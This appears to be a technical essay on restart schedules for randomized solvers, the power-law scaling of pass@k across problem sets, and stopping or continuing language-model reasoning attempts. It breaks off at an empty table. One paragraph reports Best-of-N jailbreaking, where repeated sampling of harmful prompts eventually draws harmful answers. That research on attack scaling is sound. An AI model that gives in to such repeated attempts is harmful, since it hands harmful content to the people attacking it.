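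The first 31 runs consist of sixteen with a cutoff of 1 step, eight of 2, four of 4, two of 8 and one of 16, so each cutoff receives 16 steps in total. The schedule divides the steps equally because the best cutoff is not known in advance. If the best policy takes about 16 steps, it might need sixteen runs of 1 step, four runs of 4 or a single run of 16, and the solver tries all of these.

The same idea works with random cutoffs. Ashur and Har-Peled suggest choosing cutoff t with probability proportional to 1/t². On average, the solver then spends about the same time on cutoffs between 8 and 16 as on those between 16 and 32, or on those in any other range whose upper end is twice its lower end. Many computers can also follow this rule at once without coordinating, which is useful in practice.

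In the 10-or-10,000 example, only runs with a cutoff of at least 16 can succeed. The first 30 runs all fail, using 64 steps. After that, the useful cutoffs are 16, 16, 32, 16, 16, 32, 64, and so on, which is the Luby schedule multiplied by 16. Before each later cutoff of 16, another 64 steps go to runs that are too short to succeed.

The solver reaches the i-th useful run with probability 0.8^(i−1), since all earlier ones must fail. If its cutoff is c, that run takes 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × c steps on average. Summing over i gives 106.5 steps for the useful runs and 218.3 for the short ones, or about 325 in total. (The sum can leave out the rare cutoffs above 10,000.) The Luby schedule takes 6.5 times as long as the best cutoff but is about 25 times as fast as never restarting. It spends two thirds of its time on runs that are too short to succeed.

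Solvers usually multiply the schedule by a fixed unit, which can remove most of this waste if the unit is chosen with a little knowledge of run times. For example, *Restart Strategy Selection using Machine Learning Techniques* (Haim and Walsh, 2009) describes a solver whose unit is 512 conflicts (points where the search runs into a contradiction). In the example above, a unit of 10 steps would make the schedule 10, 10, 20, 10, 10, 20, 40 and so on, and would reduce the expected time from 325 steps to 70.

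### How good the schedule is

Whatever the distribution, the expected time under the Luby schedule is O(L log L), meaning at most a constant times L log L when L is large. The proof starts with the cutoff t that minimizes t/q(t), with p = q(t) and W = t/p. *Black-box Acceleration of Las Vegas Algorithms and Algorithmic Reverse Jensen's Inequalities* shows that W is between L and 2L, so it is enough to bound the expected time in terms of W.

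Rounding t up to the next power of two less than doubles it. Every run with at least this cutoff succeeds with probability p or more, so the solver needs at most 1/p of them on average. At the rounded cutoff, these runs would take less than 2t/p = 2W steps. The schedule divides its time almost equally between cutoffs, so every other cutoff used so far has taken the same time to within a factor of about two. Each cutoff is twice the one below, so the schedule has used only about log W of them by then. The total is therefore at most a constant times W log W.

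*Black-box Acceleration* gives the original bound in full as 192·L·(log₂ L + 5). For the example, this is over 100,000 steps, while the true figure is 325. The bound describes how the time grows with L but is of little use for predicting the time on a particular problem.

The schedule also makes very long waits unlikely. After a total of x steps, it has made roughly x/(t log x) runs that were long enough, and all of them have failed with probability at most (1 − p) to that power. The chance that the problem is still unsolved is then at most about

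e^(−a·x / (W log x)),

where a is a constant. Apart from the logarithm, this is an exponential tail, and it falls faster than any power of x even if the original running times had a heavy tail. In the example, the problem is still unsolved with probability 51% after 192 steps, 21% after 448, 3.5% after 1,024 and 0.1% after 2,304. Without restarts it would be 80% at each of these points.

No schedule chosen without knowing the distribution can do better in general by more than a constant factor. To see why, take W = 1,024 and eleven possible solvers. The first finishes after 1 step with probability 1/1,024 and otherwise runs forever. The second finishes after 2 steps with probability 2/1,024, the third after 4 steps with probability 4/1,024, and so on up to the eleventh, which always finishes after 1,024 steps. Every solver has a best expected time of 1,024 steps, but each needs a different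 cutoff to achieve it.

To have an even chance of success with each of these solvers, a schedule needs at least 512 runs of 1 step or more, 256 runs of 2 or more, 128 of 4 or more, and so on, down to one run of 1,024. A long run also counts towards the shorter lengths, but the total is still at least 3,328 steps. Doubling W adds one more solver, which adds roughly another W/4 to the total, so the total grows like W log W. A schedule that has used less time than this has less than an even chance with at least one solver, so its expected time with that solver is also of order W log W.

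This lower bound applies to the worst case for a given L, and a schedule can do better on particular distributions. If every run takes exactly 1,024 steps, restarting is pointless, and the Luby schedule takes 11,264 steps because it tries all the shorter cutoffs first. *Black-box Acceleration* constructs a randomised schedule that takes at most 23 times as long as the original solver when every run takes the same time, however long that is. The Luby schedule's factor is only 11 for runs of 1,024 steps, but it grows without limit as runs get longer.

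The guarantee also concerns the expected time to a solution, not the chance of finding one within a budget. *Monitor Accuracy Isn't the Answer* (2026), a paper on restarting AI agents, points out that a Luby schedule cut off at a finite budget need not improve the chance of success. In the example, the Luby schedule can't succeed before step 74, so it has no chance with a budget of 60 steps. With the same budget, a single uninterrupted run has a 20% chance, and six runs of 10 steps have a 74% chance.

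### Restarts in practice

Lorenz and Nickerl compared these policies on probSAT, a local search solver for logical formulas. They trained a machine-learning system to predict a formula's distribution of running times and calculate a cutoff, or recommend none. They then ran each policy 100 times on each of 100 new formulas.

One formula was so hard that some runs hit the overall limit of 100 billion steps. Restarting at the predicted cutoff solved it in 72 of the 100 runs, the Luby schedule in 47, and never restarting in 28. On the other 99 formulas, however, the predicted cutoffs were on average only 1.063 times as fast as never restarting. Among the formulas for which the system recommended restarts, the factor rose to 1.216 on the 33 with the longest running times.

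The Luby schedule did worse than no restarts at all. The predicted cutoffs were 2.725 times as fast as the schedule on average, so the schedule took about 2.6 times as long as never restarting. This fits the theory, because ProbSAT's running times on most of these formulas have mild tails. Restarts could therefore save little time, and the schedule still lost time on its short runs. The solver's designers had also tuned it to run without restarts, which leaves less for a cutoff to improve.

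A fixed cutoff that works well on one formula can work very badly on another. A version of probSAT built for competitions used cutoffs of 10 million and 100 million steps on every formula. Lorenz and Nickerl found that these cutoffs were too low by several orders of magnitude on some formulas and performed worse overall than cutoffs calculated from any of the fitted distributions.

Misestimating the chance of an early success is just as harmful. Wörz and Lorenz give the example of a fitted curve that puts the probability of a run finishing within the cutoff at 0.001 when it is really 0.0001. The difference of 0.0009 would be invisible on a graph of the distribution, but the solver would need ten times as many runs as expected, so the search would take ten times as long. The best cutoff often depends on rare quick successes, which are the hardest part of a distribution to measure.

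Each restart also takes time, because the program has to load and set up again. In the 10-or-10,000 example, if every start took an extra 100 steps, a cutoff of 10 would take 550 steps on average, against 8,102 without restarts. At an extra 2,000 steps per start, never restarting would be slightly faster. Nikitin and Belan (2023), in *Constructing efficient strategies for the process optimization by restart*, offer a cautious rule that using the median running time as the cutoff is sure to help if the median is less than half the difference between the mean running time and the setup time.

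Restarting can help much more in robot motion planning than it does for probSAT. A common type of planner looks for a path around obstacles by growing a tree of reachable positions from random samples, and an unlucky early branch can leave it searching for a long time. Amato, Ashur and Har-Peled (2025), in *Faster Sampling-Based Motion Planning via Restarts*, report that restarts made such planners at least three times as fast on tasks where running times varied widely, but gave no advantage on a task where running times were stable.

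Amato and colleagues also explain why running many copies in parallel is a poor substitute for restarting. If a run has a 1% chance of finishing within a second and otherwise goes on indefinitely, all 64 of 64 copies get stuck about 53% of the time, whereas a single computer that restarts every second finishes in 100 seconds on average. They also tried pausing unfinished runs and resuming them later, but the overhead of keeping the paused runs outweighed the work saved.

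Haim and Walsh note that the Luby guarantee does not automatically apply to clause-learning solvers, because their runs are not independent. Several competitive clause-learning solvers used the schedule anyway, but no commonly used restart schedule was best on every family of problems.

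## Why pass@k follows a power law across many problems

Restarting a solver removes a heavy tail that comes from bad luck during a run. Language models have a slow decline of their own. Over a set of problems, the unsolved share can keep falling through thousands of attempts without reaching zero. Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Monkeys*, measured this decline on five sets of maths and coding problems, with up to 10,000 attempts per problem. (The title refers to the monkeys that would eventually type Shakespeare.)

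The weakest models gained the most. Pythia-160M, a very small model, solved 0.27% of problems from MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems, with one attempt each and 57% with 10,000. Gemma-2B went from 0.02% to 7.1% on CodeContests, which consists of competitive programming problems. On SWE-bench Lite, which tests whether models can fix real software bugs, DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct went from 15.9% with one attempt to 56% with 250. The best system at the time solved 43% with one attempt. All of these models are old, and their attempts were short, with a limit of 512 tokens on the maths problems, but the shape of the curves is still of interest.

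For several models, each tenfold increase in attempts added roughly the same amount to pass@k. Brown and colleagues fitted most of the curves with the formula

pass@k = exp(−a·k^(−b)),

where a and b are positive constants. Taking logarithms gives −ln(pass@k) = a·k^(−b). When pass@k is close to 1, −ln(pass@k) is almost the same as the unsolved share (at 95%, for example, it is 5.1%). Near the top of the curve, the formula therefore makes the unsolved share fall like a power of k.

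### Exponential curves with a power-law average

This is odd, because the chance that any single problem remains unsolved after k attempts is (1 − p)^k, which falls exponentially. With p = 0.01, it is 37% after 100 attempts and 0.004% after 1,000. A power law with an exponent of 0.5 would fall only to about a third of its value between 100 and 1,000 attempts. Schaeffer and colleagues asked how the average of a set of curves can fall like a power law if every curve in the set falls exponentially.

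The curves fall at different speeds. A problem with success rate p usually stays unsolved until k is around 1/p, and the model has almost certainly solved it soon afterwards. After k attempts, the unsolved problems are therefore roughly those with p below 1/k. If the share of problems with p below x is proportional to x^α, this group shrinks like k^(−α), and the average failure rate can't fall faster than that.

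To make this exact, let f(p) be the density of success rates over the set of problems. The unsolved share is

1 − pass@k = ∫ (1 − p)^k f(p) dp,

with the integral running from 0 to 1. Suppose that f(p) is close to C·p^(α−1) when p is small, for some positive constants C and α. For large k, the factor (1 − p)^k is close to e^(−kp), which is negligible unless p is at most a few times 1/k. Only the density near zero then matters, and substituting z = kp gives

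1 − pass@k ≈ C ∫ e^(−kp) p^(α−1) dp = C·k^(−α) ∫ e^(−z) z^(α−1) dz = C·Γ(α)·k^(−α).

The last integral is the gamma function Γ(α), which depends only on α. The easier problems don't affect the exponent, however many there are, because the model solves them long before k is large.

Schaeffer and colleagues also prove the converse. If the unsolved share falls like A·k^(−α), then the density of p near zero must behave like (A/Γ(α))·p^(α−1). The proof assumes that no group of problems has p exactly equal to zero, and that the density is continuous near zero and doesn't oscillate wildly. Without the assumption about oscillations, Karamata's theorem still gives the corresponding power law for the share of problems with p below x. If attempts are independent, a true power law in k can therefore only come from a power law in the success rates.

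If the density is finite and positive at p = 0, the exponent is 1. For example, if success rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the unsolved share after k attempts is 1/(k + 1). An exponent below 1 means that the density grows without limit as p approaches 0, so the set contains far more nearly impossible problems than an even spread would.

### Sets of problems without a power law

If every problem has the same p, the average is the single-problem curve and falls exponentially. It also falls exponentially whenever p has a lower limit above zero. For example, if no problem has a success rate below 1%, the unsolved share after k attempts is at most 0.99^k, however the rates above 1% are distributed.

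The decline can still be slow over many attempts before it becomes exponential. Suppose that the logarithm of p is evenly spread between p = 0.00001 and p = 0.1. Each factor of ten in p then contains a quarter of the problems, so between about 10 and 100,000 attempts, each tenfold increase solves roughly another quarter. Brown and colleagues saw this steady growth for several models. But this distribution has no power-law tail, and beyond 100,000 attempts the unsolved share falls exponentially.

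A distribution can also extend to zero and still contain too few hard problems to produce a power law. *Don't Let Gains FADE* (Decugis, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) considers densities that vanish near zero at least as fast as exp(−c/p), where c is a positive constant. The unsolved share then falls at least as fast as exp(−c′√k) for some positive constant c′, which is faster than any power of k.

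*Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (Hughes and colleagues, 2024) tested models on harmful prompts and counted an attempt as a success if the model gave the harmful answer. The curves for most models followed a power law, but the curve for Llama 3 8B fell faster. Schaeffer and colleagues explain that every prompt in the set succeeded against this model within the 10,000 attempts allowed, so the set had no tail of very low success rates.

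If some problems have p = 0, pass@k levels off below 100%. None of the eight Pythia models solved any CodeContests problem in 10,000 attempts. Their success rates may be tiny or exactly zero, and it is impossible to tell which from an experiment of this size. Zero is possible because the sampling setting discarded the least likely tokens at each step, which made some programs impossible to generate.

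A faulty checker can also give a problem a success rate of zero. Llama-3-70B-Instruct solved all but one of a sample of 128 GSM8K problems. In the one it missed, a man bets on three horse races, and the dataset gives his average loss as $3 when it is $3.50. A model that always reasons correctly would never pass that problem, so its pass@k on the sample would stay at 127/128, or 99.2%.

### The Beta model

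Levi (2024), in *A Simple Model of Inference Scaling Laws*, describes the spread of difficulty with a Beta distribution, a standard family of distributions on the interval from 0 to 1. Its density is proportional to

p^(α−1)·(1 − p)^(β−1).

A small α puts many problems near p = 0, and a large β makes easy problems rare. (Levi applies the distribution to the probability of failure, so his β is the α used here.) Near zero the second factor is close to 1, so the unsolved share falls like k^(−α) for large k. The exact value is a simple product:

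1 − pass@k = β/(α+β) × (β+1)/(α+β+1) × … × (β+k−1)/(α+β+k−1).

If α = 0.5 and β = 1, the share of problems with p below x is √x, so half of the problems have a success rate below 25%, a tenth below 1%, and a hundredth below 0.01%. The average success rate, pass@1, is 33%. For large k, the unsolved share is about 0.886/√k, which gives 8.9% at k = 100 (the exact product gives 8.8%) and 0.89% at k = 10,000.

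Levi fitted the model to several of the maths and coding curves from Brown and colleagues, adding a factor that lets pass@k level off below 100%. The exponent α was typically about 0.35, and β lay between 2 and 20. With α = 0.35 and β = 10, pass@1 is 3.4%, and the unsolved share is 43% after 100 attempts and 8.8% after 10,000. The unsolved share is then nearly proportional to (k + 9.7)^(−0.35), so the curve looks like a power law only once k is well above 10. *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (2025) also assumes that success rates follow a Beta distribution.

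The Beta distribution is convenient here, but the argument doesn't require it. Any distribution that behaves the same way near zero gives the same exponent. Schaeffer and colleagues, for example, used a related family with an adjustable upper limit, because for many of the models even the easiest problem had a success rate of only 1% or 10%.

### Exponents for maths and coding problems

Schaeffer and colleagues fitted the formula exp(−a·k^(−b)) to seven Pythia models on 128 MATH problems. The table shows the fitted exponents and the pass@k values calculated from the curves.

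| Model | Exponent b | pass@1 | pass@100 | pass@10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 70M | 0.194 | 0.03% | 4% | 26% |
| Pythia 160M | 0.280 | 0.14% | 16% | 61% |
| Pythia 410M | 0.286 | 0.40% | 23% | 67% |
| Pythia 1B | 0.315 | 0.43% | 28% | 74% |
| Pythia 2.8B | 0.336 | 1.7% | 42% | 83% |
| Pythia 6.9B | 0.348 | 1.4% | 42% | 84% |
| Pythia 12B | 0.370 | 1.6% | 47% | 87% |

All seven exponents are well below 1, and they rise with model size. Once pass@k is high, halving the share of unsolved problems takes about 6.5 times as many attempts with an exponent of 0.37, and about 36 times as many with an exponent of 0.194.

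These exponents describe −ln(pass@k), which is close to the unsolved share only when pass@k is close to 1, and most of the measurements have lower values. On the fitted curve for the 12B model, the unsolved share falls from 98% to 53% over the first hundred attempts, an average exponent of 0.14. Between 1,000 and 10,000 attempts the exponent is 0.33, still slightly below 0.37.

The formula also can't be right at small k. Two attempts can't more than double the chance of success, so pass@2 is at most twice pass@1. All seven fitted curves exceed this limit. On the 70M model's curve, pass@2 is 2.7 times pass@1.

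The exponent depends substantially on the choice of formula. For Pythia-160M, Brown and colleagues measured a pass@k of 0.27% with one attempt and 57% with 10,000, while the fitted curve gives 0.14% and 61%. A Beta distribution chosen to match both measurements has an α of about 0.17 instead of 0.28. Two points give only a rough estimate, but both formulas describe the same model on the same problems. Decugis and colleagues found that a plain power law similarly overestimated pass@k at small k for coding models trained to reason, so they replaced k with k + k₀ and fitted the shift k₀ as well.

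Stronger models can have larger exponents. Llama-3-8B-Instruct left 17.1% of its MATH problems unsolved after 100 attempts and 1.56% after 10,000, which corresponds to an exponent of 0.52 over that range. On SWE-bench Lite, DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct had an average exponent of about 0.12 over the first 250 attempts. The formal proof curve for Llama-3-8B-Instruct on MiniF2F did not follow the formula closely.

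Brown and colleagues noticed that, with k on a logarithmic scale, the curves of models from the same family look alike apart from a sideways shift. Such a shift would occur if one model's success rates were all a fixed multiple of another's, because when a success rate p is small, only the product of p and k matters. But the shift would leave the exponent unchanged, and the Pythia exponents nearly double from the smallest model to the largest. Either the curves differ in shape, or the formula gives different exponents because each model covers a different part of a similar curve.

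### What repeated failure reveals

The chance of solving a randomly chosen problem falls as failures accumulate. Under the Beta model, the expected success rate of a problem that is still unsolved after m attempts is

α / (α + β + m).

With α = 0.5 and β = 1, this is 33% before the first attempt, 4.3% after 10 failures and 0.5% after 100. As in the earlier example with two problems, the figure falls because the easy problems have dropped out, not because any problem has become harder.

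Out of 1,000 such problems, about 500 have a success rate above 25%. After 100 attempts on each, about 88 are still unsolved, and half of these have a success rate below roughly 0.2%. The model's chance of solving any given problem is the same on attempt 101 as on attempt 1, but the average success rate on the unsolved problems falls by a factor of nearly 70 because the easier ones tend to be solved first.

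After a large number m of failed attempts, the expected success rate on the next attempt is close to α/m. This matches the hazard rate of a solver whose running time has a power-law tail. With α = 0.5, a problem that is still unsolved after k attempts has about a 29% chance of being solved in the next k, whether k is 100 or 10,000.

### Why restarts can't remove this tail

Let T be the number of attempts needed to solve a randomly chosen problem. The probability that T exceeds k is the unsolved share after k attempts, so when pass@k follows a power law, T has a heavy tail. The mean of T is infinite when α is 1 or less, as with the solvers. Meir and colleagues note that α is commonly below 1, as it is in all the fits above.

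Each problem takes 1/p attempts on average, which is finite. The infinite mean comes from averaging 1/p over problems. Among 128 problems with α = 0.5 and β = 1, the hardest typically has a success rate of around 1 in 16,000, so it takes about 16,000 attempts and adds about 128 to the set's average. Among 10,000 problems, the hardest typically has a success rate of around 1 in 100 million and adds about 10,000. The average keeps growing with the size of the set, just as the average running time of a heavy-tailed solver keeps growing with the number of runs.

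The solvers' run times had a heavy tail even on a single Latin square, so a restart could replace a long run with a short one. For a language model, the heavy tail appears only when different problems are pooled, and each new attempt at the same problem has the same probability p of success.

The formula for the expected time with a fixed cutoff confirms this. Suppose we stop after c failed attempts on a problem and start again. Each block of up to c attempts takes (1 − (1 − p)^c)/p attempts on average and succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)^c. Dividing the average length by the success probability gives an expected total of 1/p attempts for every c. The Luby schedule would also give 1/p, because every attempt is already a restart and a schedule only groups the attempts differently.

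Putting the pooled curve into the same formula gives a correct result only if each restart also draws a new problem. With α = 0.5 and β = 1, pass@1 is 1/3, so the formula gives an expected 3 attempts with a cutoff of one attempt, compared with infinitely many without a cutoff. Meir and colleagues use it this way, moving to another problem after a failure. This solves more problems with a given budget but doesn't help someone who needs the answer to a particular hard problem.

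Restart theory can still help indirectly, by helping us choose how many tokens to allow each attempt. This choice changes p, and may do so by different amounts on different problems. Suppose a better cutoff doubles the success rate of every hard problem with the same compute per attempt. For large k, this is equivalent to doubling the number of attempts. With α = 0.35, the unsolved share falls by about 22%, and the exponent stays the same. To change the exponent, the new cutoff would have to raise success rates by ever larger factors as p approaches zero.

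### How well the data support a power law

Strictly speaking, a benchmark with a hundred or so problems, tested over a few factors of ten in k, can't establish a power law. Any finite set of solvable problems has a hardest one, and once k is well above 1/p for that problem, the unsolved share falls exponentially. For 128 problems with α = 0.5 and β = 1, the power law ends at around 16,000 attempts.

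The end of a measured curve also depends on very few problems. The 1.56% that Llama-3-8B-Instruct left unsolved on MATH is 2 problems out of 128. If it had solved one of them, the exponent between 100 and 10,000 attempts would have been 0.67 instead of 0.52. More attempts would not reduce this uncertainty, because it comes from the choice of problems. And if a problem has no successes in 10,000 attempts, its success rate could be anything from zero to about 0.03%, so the data contain almost no information about the density near zero, which the theorem depends on.

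Quite different distributions of success rates can produce nearly the same curve. Suppose a benchmark contains only five kinds of problem, with success rates of 50%, 5%, 0.5%, 0.05% and 0.005%, which make up 62.4%, 25.5%, 8.4%, 2.3% and 1.4% of the set. The table compares the unsolved share of this benchmark with the unsolved share under the Beta model (α = 0.5, β = 1).

| Attempts (k) | Beta model | Five kinds of problem |
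|---|---|---|
| 1 | 66.7% | 67.5% |
| 10 | 27.0% | 27.0% |
| 100 | 8.8% | 8.8% |
| 1,000 | 2.8% | 2.8% |
| 10,000 | 0.89% | 0.86% |
| 100,000 | 0.28% | 0.01% |

Up to 10,000 attempts, the two curves stay within about 10% of each other, even between the values in the table. That difference is too small to detect with 128 problems. At 100,000 attempts the curves differ by a factor of 30, so an extrapolation that far depends heavily on which curve is used.

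The explanation of the slow decline still holds despite this objection, because it doesn't need an exact power law. In both sets in the table, success rates span several orders of magnitude and the easy problems are solved first. The fitted exponent is a fair summary of that spread over the measured range.

Levi's second model poses a more serious challenge because it doesn't involve differences between problems. All problems have the same success rate, but successive attempts are correlated, so k attempts count as fewer than k independent ones. In one version, the second attempt counts as half an independent attempt, the third as a third, and so on, so the total grows only like the logarithm of k. If each independent attempt fails with probability 0.7, the unsolved share falls like k^(−0.36), close to the exponent of 0.35 from the Beta model. Levi found that this kind of model also approximates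 the measured curves well at large k.

If this second model were true, the hazard of success on each problem would fall over successive attempts, and a restart could help. We can't tell the two models apart from the curve for the whole set, but we can from how the attempts were made. Brown and colleagues ran every attempt separately from the same prompt, so a failure on one could not affect the next. Success rates also varied widely between problems. Out of 128 GSM8K problems, Llama-3-8B-Instruct solved 84 on more than three quarters of its attempts and 5 on fewer than a tenth. Levi presents the correlated model only as an effective description. It could be literally true of a system that shows the language model its earlier attempts, since the attempts would no longer be independent.

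None of this explains why success rates cluster near zero. Schaeffer and colleagues suggest that benchmark designers deliberately include a wide range of difficulty, and that researchers are more likely to report a curve when it follows a simple law. If the first suggestion is right, the exponent depends on the designer's choices as well as on the model. Removing the easier half of a benchmark would roughly double the unsolved share at large k without changing the exponent. If the designer instead removed every problem with a success rate below 1 in 1,000, pass@1 would barely change, but the unsolved share would fall exponentially after a few thousand attempts.

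## Stopping, restarting or continuing a reasoning attempt

Every new attempt is already a restart, so a restart policy might help only by stopping an attempt before it finishes. A reasoning model can write tens of thousands of tokens before it answers, and someone who stops it after 4,000 can use the remaining tokens for fresh attempts. Whether this helps depends on how the hazard of success changes as an attempt on a particular problem goes on.

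### What a success costs in tokens

Let N be the number of tokens an attempt would take if nobody stopped it, and let q(c) be the probability that it gives a correct answer within c tokens. With a cutoff of c, an attempt takes N or c tokens, whichever is smaller, and the average number of attempts per success is 1/q(c). Therefore

tokens per success = E[min(N, c)] / q(c),

where E stands for the average over attempts.

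This is the cutoff formula for solvers, with one change. Unlike a Las Vegas algorithm, a language model can stop early with a wrong answer, so a failed attempt can use less compute than the cutoff allows. The numerator therefore depends on when both failed and successful attempts end.

On a hypothetical problem A, 20% of attempts succeed at 4,000 tokens, 10% succeed at 18,000, and the other 70% fail at 32,000. With a cutoff of 4,000 tokens, one in five attempts succeeds, so a success takes an average of 5 × 4,000 = 20,000 tokens. With a cutoff of 32,000, attempts average 0.2 × 4,000 + 0.1 × 18,000 + 0.7 × 32,000 = 25,000 tokens and 30% succeed, so a success takes an average of about 83,000 tokens.

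Continuing long attempts does produce more successes, but each one takes many tokens. Out of 100 attempts, 80 are still running after 4,000 tokens. Continuing all 80 to 18,000 tokens uses another 1.12 million tokens and yields 10 more successes, an average of 112,000 extra tokens per success.

Now take a problem, B, on which 30% of attempts succeed at 18,000 tokens and the rest fail at 32,000.

| Cutoff | Tokens per success, problem A | Tokens per success, problem B |
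|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 20,000 | never succeeds |
| 18,000 | 51,000 | 60,000 |
| 32,000 | 83,000 | 93,000 |

At a cutoff of 32,000, problems A and B both have p = 0.3, so their pass@k curves are identical. The cutoff that is best for A makes B impossible to solve, and we couldn't tell this from these success rates.

How failed attempts end matters just as much. Suppose the failed attempts on A gave a wrong answer after 2,000 tokens instead of running to 32,000. A success would then take 13,000 tokens with a cutoff of 4,000 and about 13,300 with no cutoff. A restart policy therefore saves almost nothing when failed attempts end quickly on their own.

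A long prompt also changes the best cutoff, because the model processes it again on each attempt. *BOSS* (2026), a method for dividing a fixed number of tokens between generating answers and choosing among them, counts both prompt and output tokens for every call. We do the same here by adding the prompt's length to the numerator. With a prompt of 20,000 tokens, a success on A takes 120,000 tokens at the 4,000 cutoff and about 117,000 at the 18,000 cutoff, so the longer attempts become slightly more efficient.

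How much a cutoff reduces accuracy depends on the model as well as the problem. *On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning* (2026) reports accuracy for six recent models on maths problems under caps from 1,000 to 32,000 tokens. The models that wrote less when uncapped tended to lose less accuracy under a cap.

The formula counts every interrupted attempt as a failure, but unfinished reasoning can still yield a correct answer. In *The Coupling Tax*, Nie, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran Qwen3-8B on GSM8K with a cap of 512 tokens and searched the unfinished text for an answer. The model finished on 37.4% of the problems, and 99.0% of those answers were right. On the rest, the extracted answer was right 31.8% of the time. The researchers ran each problem once, without random sampling, so part of the gap in accuracy comes from easier problems being more likely to finish within the cap.

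Besides stopping or continuing an unfinished attempt, one can ask the model to answer from the reasoning it has so far, which can make the attempt more useful. On MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, Nie and colleagues tried a short direct answer first. If the model didn't finish that answer, they let it reason for up to 4,096 tokens and passed any unfinished reasoning to a separate answering step. This procedure solved 74.0% of the problems, compared with 71.0% for ordinary reasoning capped at 4,096 tokens.

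### How long responses run

Response lengths vary widely even for a single prompt. *Scheduling LLM Inference with Uncertainty-Aware Output Length Predictions* (2026) took 1,000 prompts from real chatbot conversations and generated 100 responses to each. On average, the 99th-percentile length was about 11 times the median, and the longest 10% of responses contained 36% of the tokens.

The researchers then tested which distributions fitted the 100 lengths for each prompt.

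| Distribution | Share of prompts where the fit passed |
|---|---|
| Log-t | 93.1% |
| Lognormal | 60.3% |
| Gamma | 32.0% |
| Weibull | 19.0% |
| Exponential | 10.7% |

If response lengths followed an exponential distribution, a response would be equally likely to end at every token, which is clearly wrong for most prompts. In a log-t distribution, the logarithm of the length follows Student's t, a bell-shaped curve with heavier tails than the normal. The log-t has three adjustable parameters and the exponential has only one, which explains some of the difference in fit, but a two-parameter version of the log-t still passed for 90.6% of prompts.

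The researchers also derive a heavy tail from how responses end. A response ends when the model draws a special end token. Suppose the chance p of drawing it at each step is constant within a response but differs between responses, with a density proportional to p^(α−1) near zero. The share of responses longer than n tokens then falls like n^(−α). The same calculation gives a power law for pass@k, with attempts in place of tokens and the chance of success in place of the chance of stopping.

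The fitted curve and the theorem differ in the extreme tail. The tail of a log-t distribution falls more slowly than any power of n, so its mean is infinite. A hundred responses per prompt are too few to show which is closer to the true tail, and in practice a cap on output length makes the mean finite.

In *When Strong Reasoners Join the Pool* (November 2026), a study of how to route questions between models, Chen generated 30 responses to each MATH-500 problem with each of three models. The cap was 65,536 tokens, and only 31 of the 45,000 responses reached it. In 25 of those 31, the last 4,096 tokens were an exact repetition of a shorter passage, and in four cases that passage was a single token.

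A response stuck in a loop has practically no chance of success, so restarting it is clearly right. Loops also slowed the runs. Llama-3.3-70B finished 14,989 of its 15,000 responses in 31 minutes, and the last 11 took another 40 minutes. Chen had to drop a fourth model, Llama-3.1-8B, because it finished 4,354 responses in twelve minutes and then slowed to about one a minute.

Loops are more common among smaller models and under tighter caps. In *SEER*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave open models programming problems and capped each response at 16,384 tokens. Of the 3,298 responses that hit the cap, 2,848 (86%) repeated the same long sequence at least 20 times. On LiveCodeBench, the hardest of the three problem sets, the share of responses that hit the cap ranged from 8.8% for gpt-oss-20b to 52.7% for a 7-billion-parameter model trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs. Software can detect exact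 repetition as it happens, so it can stop these attempts without a length cutoff.

### Why length is not time to success

When the standard deviation of a solver's running time is larger than the mean, restarting at some cutoff is guaranteed to help. Response lengths met this condition for 79% of the chat prompts, so restarting at some cutoff would produce a finished response sooner for those prompts. But it would do so by selecting short responses, and the lengths alone can't show whether short responses are any good.

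Shorter responses to maths problems tend to be correct more often. For Nemotron Nano, one of the two reasoning models in the routing study, the median wrong answer was 9,924 tokens long, compared with 1,833 for the median correct answer. This is partly because hard problems produce both longer answers and more errors. But Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) generated 128 responses to each problem with two small models in *Re²* and found that longer responses were less often correct even on the same problem.

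However, failed attempts are sometimes shorter than successful ones. Bulut (2026), in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, examined 256 attempts by a 7-billion-parameter model at each of 22 problems. On two of the problems, the failed attempts were one-sixth to one-quarter as long as the successful ones, because the model sometimes answered without reasoning first.

As with solvers, it is best to stop an attempt when its chance of producing a correct answer on the next token falls below 1/L, where L is the lowest achievable average number of tokens per correct answer. Estimating this chance requires the length of every attempt, including failures, and whether each one was correct.

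Chen re-scored the routing study's responses as if the caps had been lower, which allows a rough calculation. For each part of the responses, the table gives the number of tokens used divided by the number of correct answers reached in that part.

| Part of the response | Nemotron Nano 9B | Nemotron Super 49B |
|---|---|---|
| First 8,192 tokens | 3,000 | 3,600 |
| 8,192 to 16,384 | 6,800 | 7,200 |
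| 16,384 to 32,768 | 13,000 | 15,000 |
| Beyond 32,768 | 160,000 | 115,000 |

Correct answers become steadily more expensive as responses get longer. Even so, lowering the cap from 65,536 to 8,192 would have saved little. The average cost of a correct answer would have fallen by about 7% for Nano and 10% for Super, because few responses ran that long, and the cap would have removed 5% and 7% of the correct answers. (Tokens understate the cost of the longest responses, because in most models each new token takes more computation than the last.)

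The table also doesn't show that restarting would have been better, because it pools 500 problems and the attempts still running after 8,192 tokens are mostly on hard ones. Past that point, Nano's next correct answer takes 6,800 tokens, but getting one from a fresh attempt on the same hard problem would also take far more than the average of 3,000. Continuing and restarting have to be compared on the same problem.

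### Bulut's comparison of restarts and continuations

Bulut made that comparison for two small open models, Gemma-4 E4B and Ministral-3 3B, on 89 problems of intermediate difficulty from the MATH set, giving 178 problem-model pairs. For each pair, Bulut ran one attempt of up to 16,384 tokens and cut it at a series of points between 16 and 8,192 tokens. From each point, the model continued four times, with 1,024 tokens for further reasoning and a small reserve for the answer. Bulut also ran four fresh attempts at each of four token caps, from 1,024 to 8,192.

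Both sides of the comparison use the same total number of tokens, so a continuation that adds 1,024 tokens to a 4,096-token piece of reasoning is compared with a fresh attempt of 5,120 tokens.

Researchers sometimes look for "breakthroughs", points in the reasoning after which the model suddenly starts to succeed. Most of the apparent breakthroughs in this experiment were points where the rest of the solution had become short enough to fit into the remaining 1,024 tokens, and a fresh attempt with a larger cap could also find the solution. Only 1 of the 178 pairs showed a large advantage from the existing reasoning that a 4,096-token restart could not match.

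The fresh attempts alone show why no cutoff suits every model. Bulut took the problems that a model could not solve almost immediately and counted a problem as solved if at least three of its four fresh attempts were right. The counts come from the last batch of 49 problems.

| Cap on fresh attempts | Ministral-3, problems solved |
|---|---|
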